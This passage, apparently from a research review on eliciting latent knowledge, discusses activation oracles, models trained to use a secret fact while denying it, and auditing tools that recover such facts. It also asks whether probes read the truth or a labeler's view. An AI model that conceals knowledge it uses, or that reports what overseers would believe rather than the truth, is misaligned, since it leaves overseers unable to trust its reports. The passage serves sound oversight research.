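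An oracle is a much more flexible reporter than a linear probe, so it can translate concepts that no single direction captures. But it also has everything a language model has learned about people. If the activations are unclear, it could give a plausible answer based on what usually happens or what people usually say. ARC's worry about a reporter that shares the predictor's knowledge of people seems to apply fairly strongly here.

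Two later studies found specific weaknesses in activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles fine-tuned on activations from models that hide a secret word. The fine-tuning was supposed to make the oracles better at reading those models, but it could leave them unable to report particular concepts. Other researchers had found that a linear probe can predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, while the model's stated confidence is almost uninformative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found the same problem in oracles, so an oracle can fail to report information that a far simpler probe could read.

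### Models trained to hide a fact

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the secret-word models to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the models have to infer it. The researchers recovered it both by clever prompting and by examining the models' activations.

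Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One family writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. A separate auditor model tried to guess the secret using various tools. The most effective tools wrote the first few words of the trained model's reply and let that model continue, which requires no probe, labels or access to the model's internals.

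These experiments meet the condition that the model uses a fact but gives a different answer. However, they don't include a labeler whose mistaken view the reporter might imitate. The model hides the fact because it was trained to, so the tools only have to get around that training. A human simulator answers without using the fact, so a different prompt would just produce another version of what the labeler thinks.

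### Which was cheaper to read out

Few of these studies set out to compare the effort needed to read the truth from a model with the effort needed to read somebody's view, but several report part of that comparison.

| Study | Reporter and training data | What it read out |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Linear probe, unlabeled pairs, sometimes just one | Accepted answers |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Linear probe, unlabeled pairs | Alice's stated opinion |
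| Mallen and colleagues | Linear probe, up to 4,000 labels | The truth in middle layers, sometimes the output in later ones |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Fine-tuned model, supervisor's label in the question | The supervisor's label |
| Canavan and colleagues | Linear probe, labeled number comparisons | Political leaning more than accuracy |

Programs that read truth and programs that read opinion often have about the same length and running time. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a threshold whichever of the two it reads, and it does the same arithmetic. Demski's K + log T would therefore be about the same for both, unless the weights for one have a much shorter description. In most of these experiments, the outcome was determined by how prominent each feature was in the activations, which neither program length nor running time measures.

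The tie bears on the most doubtful step of the central argument, that the truth and the labeler's view may each be easy to compute. The film-review experiment gives this step small-scale support, since both Alice's opinion and the actual sentiment were easy to find in the same activations. But the prompt stated her opinion outright, so reading it did not require the kind of inference needed to work out the labeler's view in the vault example.

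During training, the students in the weak-to-strong experiments often learned the truth before they learned their supervisor's mistakes, which suggests that the truth was easier to learn. When the mistakes followed a simple rule, such as getting the longest questions wrong, the students learned them much faster.

A direct comparison would involve training one probe for the truth and another for the labeler's view on the same model, then counting how many examples each needs to reach a given accuracy. Mallen and colleagues came close by training probes for Alice's answers and for Bob's, but they gave both kinds the same amount of data.

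### Why known facts and planted errors are not enough

Researchers can score a reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Other people usually know these answers too, and language models' training text often states them. A probe that reads "what a well-informed person would say" therefore gets the same score as one that reads the truth. Bob's mistakes can expose a probe that imitates Bob, but not one that imitates somebody who knows the capitals. When people are wrong about the vault, the well-informed person's view misleads them.

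Planted mistakes also differ from natural ones. Bob's errors follow one simple rule added by brief fine-tuning, whereas human misconceptions appear throughout a model's training text. Representing those misconceptions therefore helps the model predict the text. Burns and colleagues note two problems with their own setup: their models had already learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, and the models weren't especially good at imitating their supervisors.

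Passing more tests of this kind would help only up to a point, because the theorem of Friedl and colleagues allows for a reporter that is right in every case people can check and wrong elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues make a similar point about the practical problem of detecting illegal AI actions that people wouldn't notice. Nobody has correct labels for those cases, so people may not discover that a method fails on them until after it has caused harm.

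Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating their experiment with image models that had learned from pictures alone, without human labels or captions. These models couldn't have picked up the answers from human text. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same image model trained on correct labels 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between the other two. But people can still recognize the objects in the pictures, so the correct labels are again what a person would say.

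In the game-playing version of Christiano's proposal, researchers could train a reporter on Go positions that human players judge correctly and test it on positions that they misjudge. A strong Go program can judge positions that no person understands, and playing the game out many times can show whether its answer about a group of stones was right.
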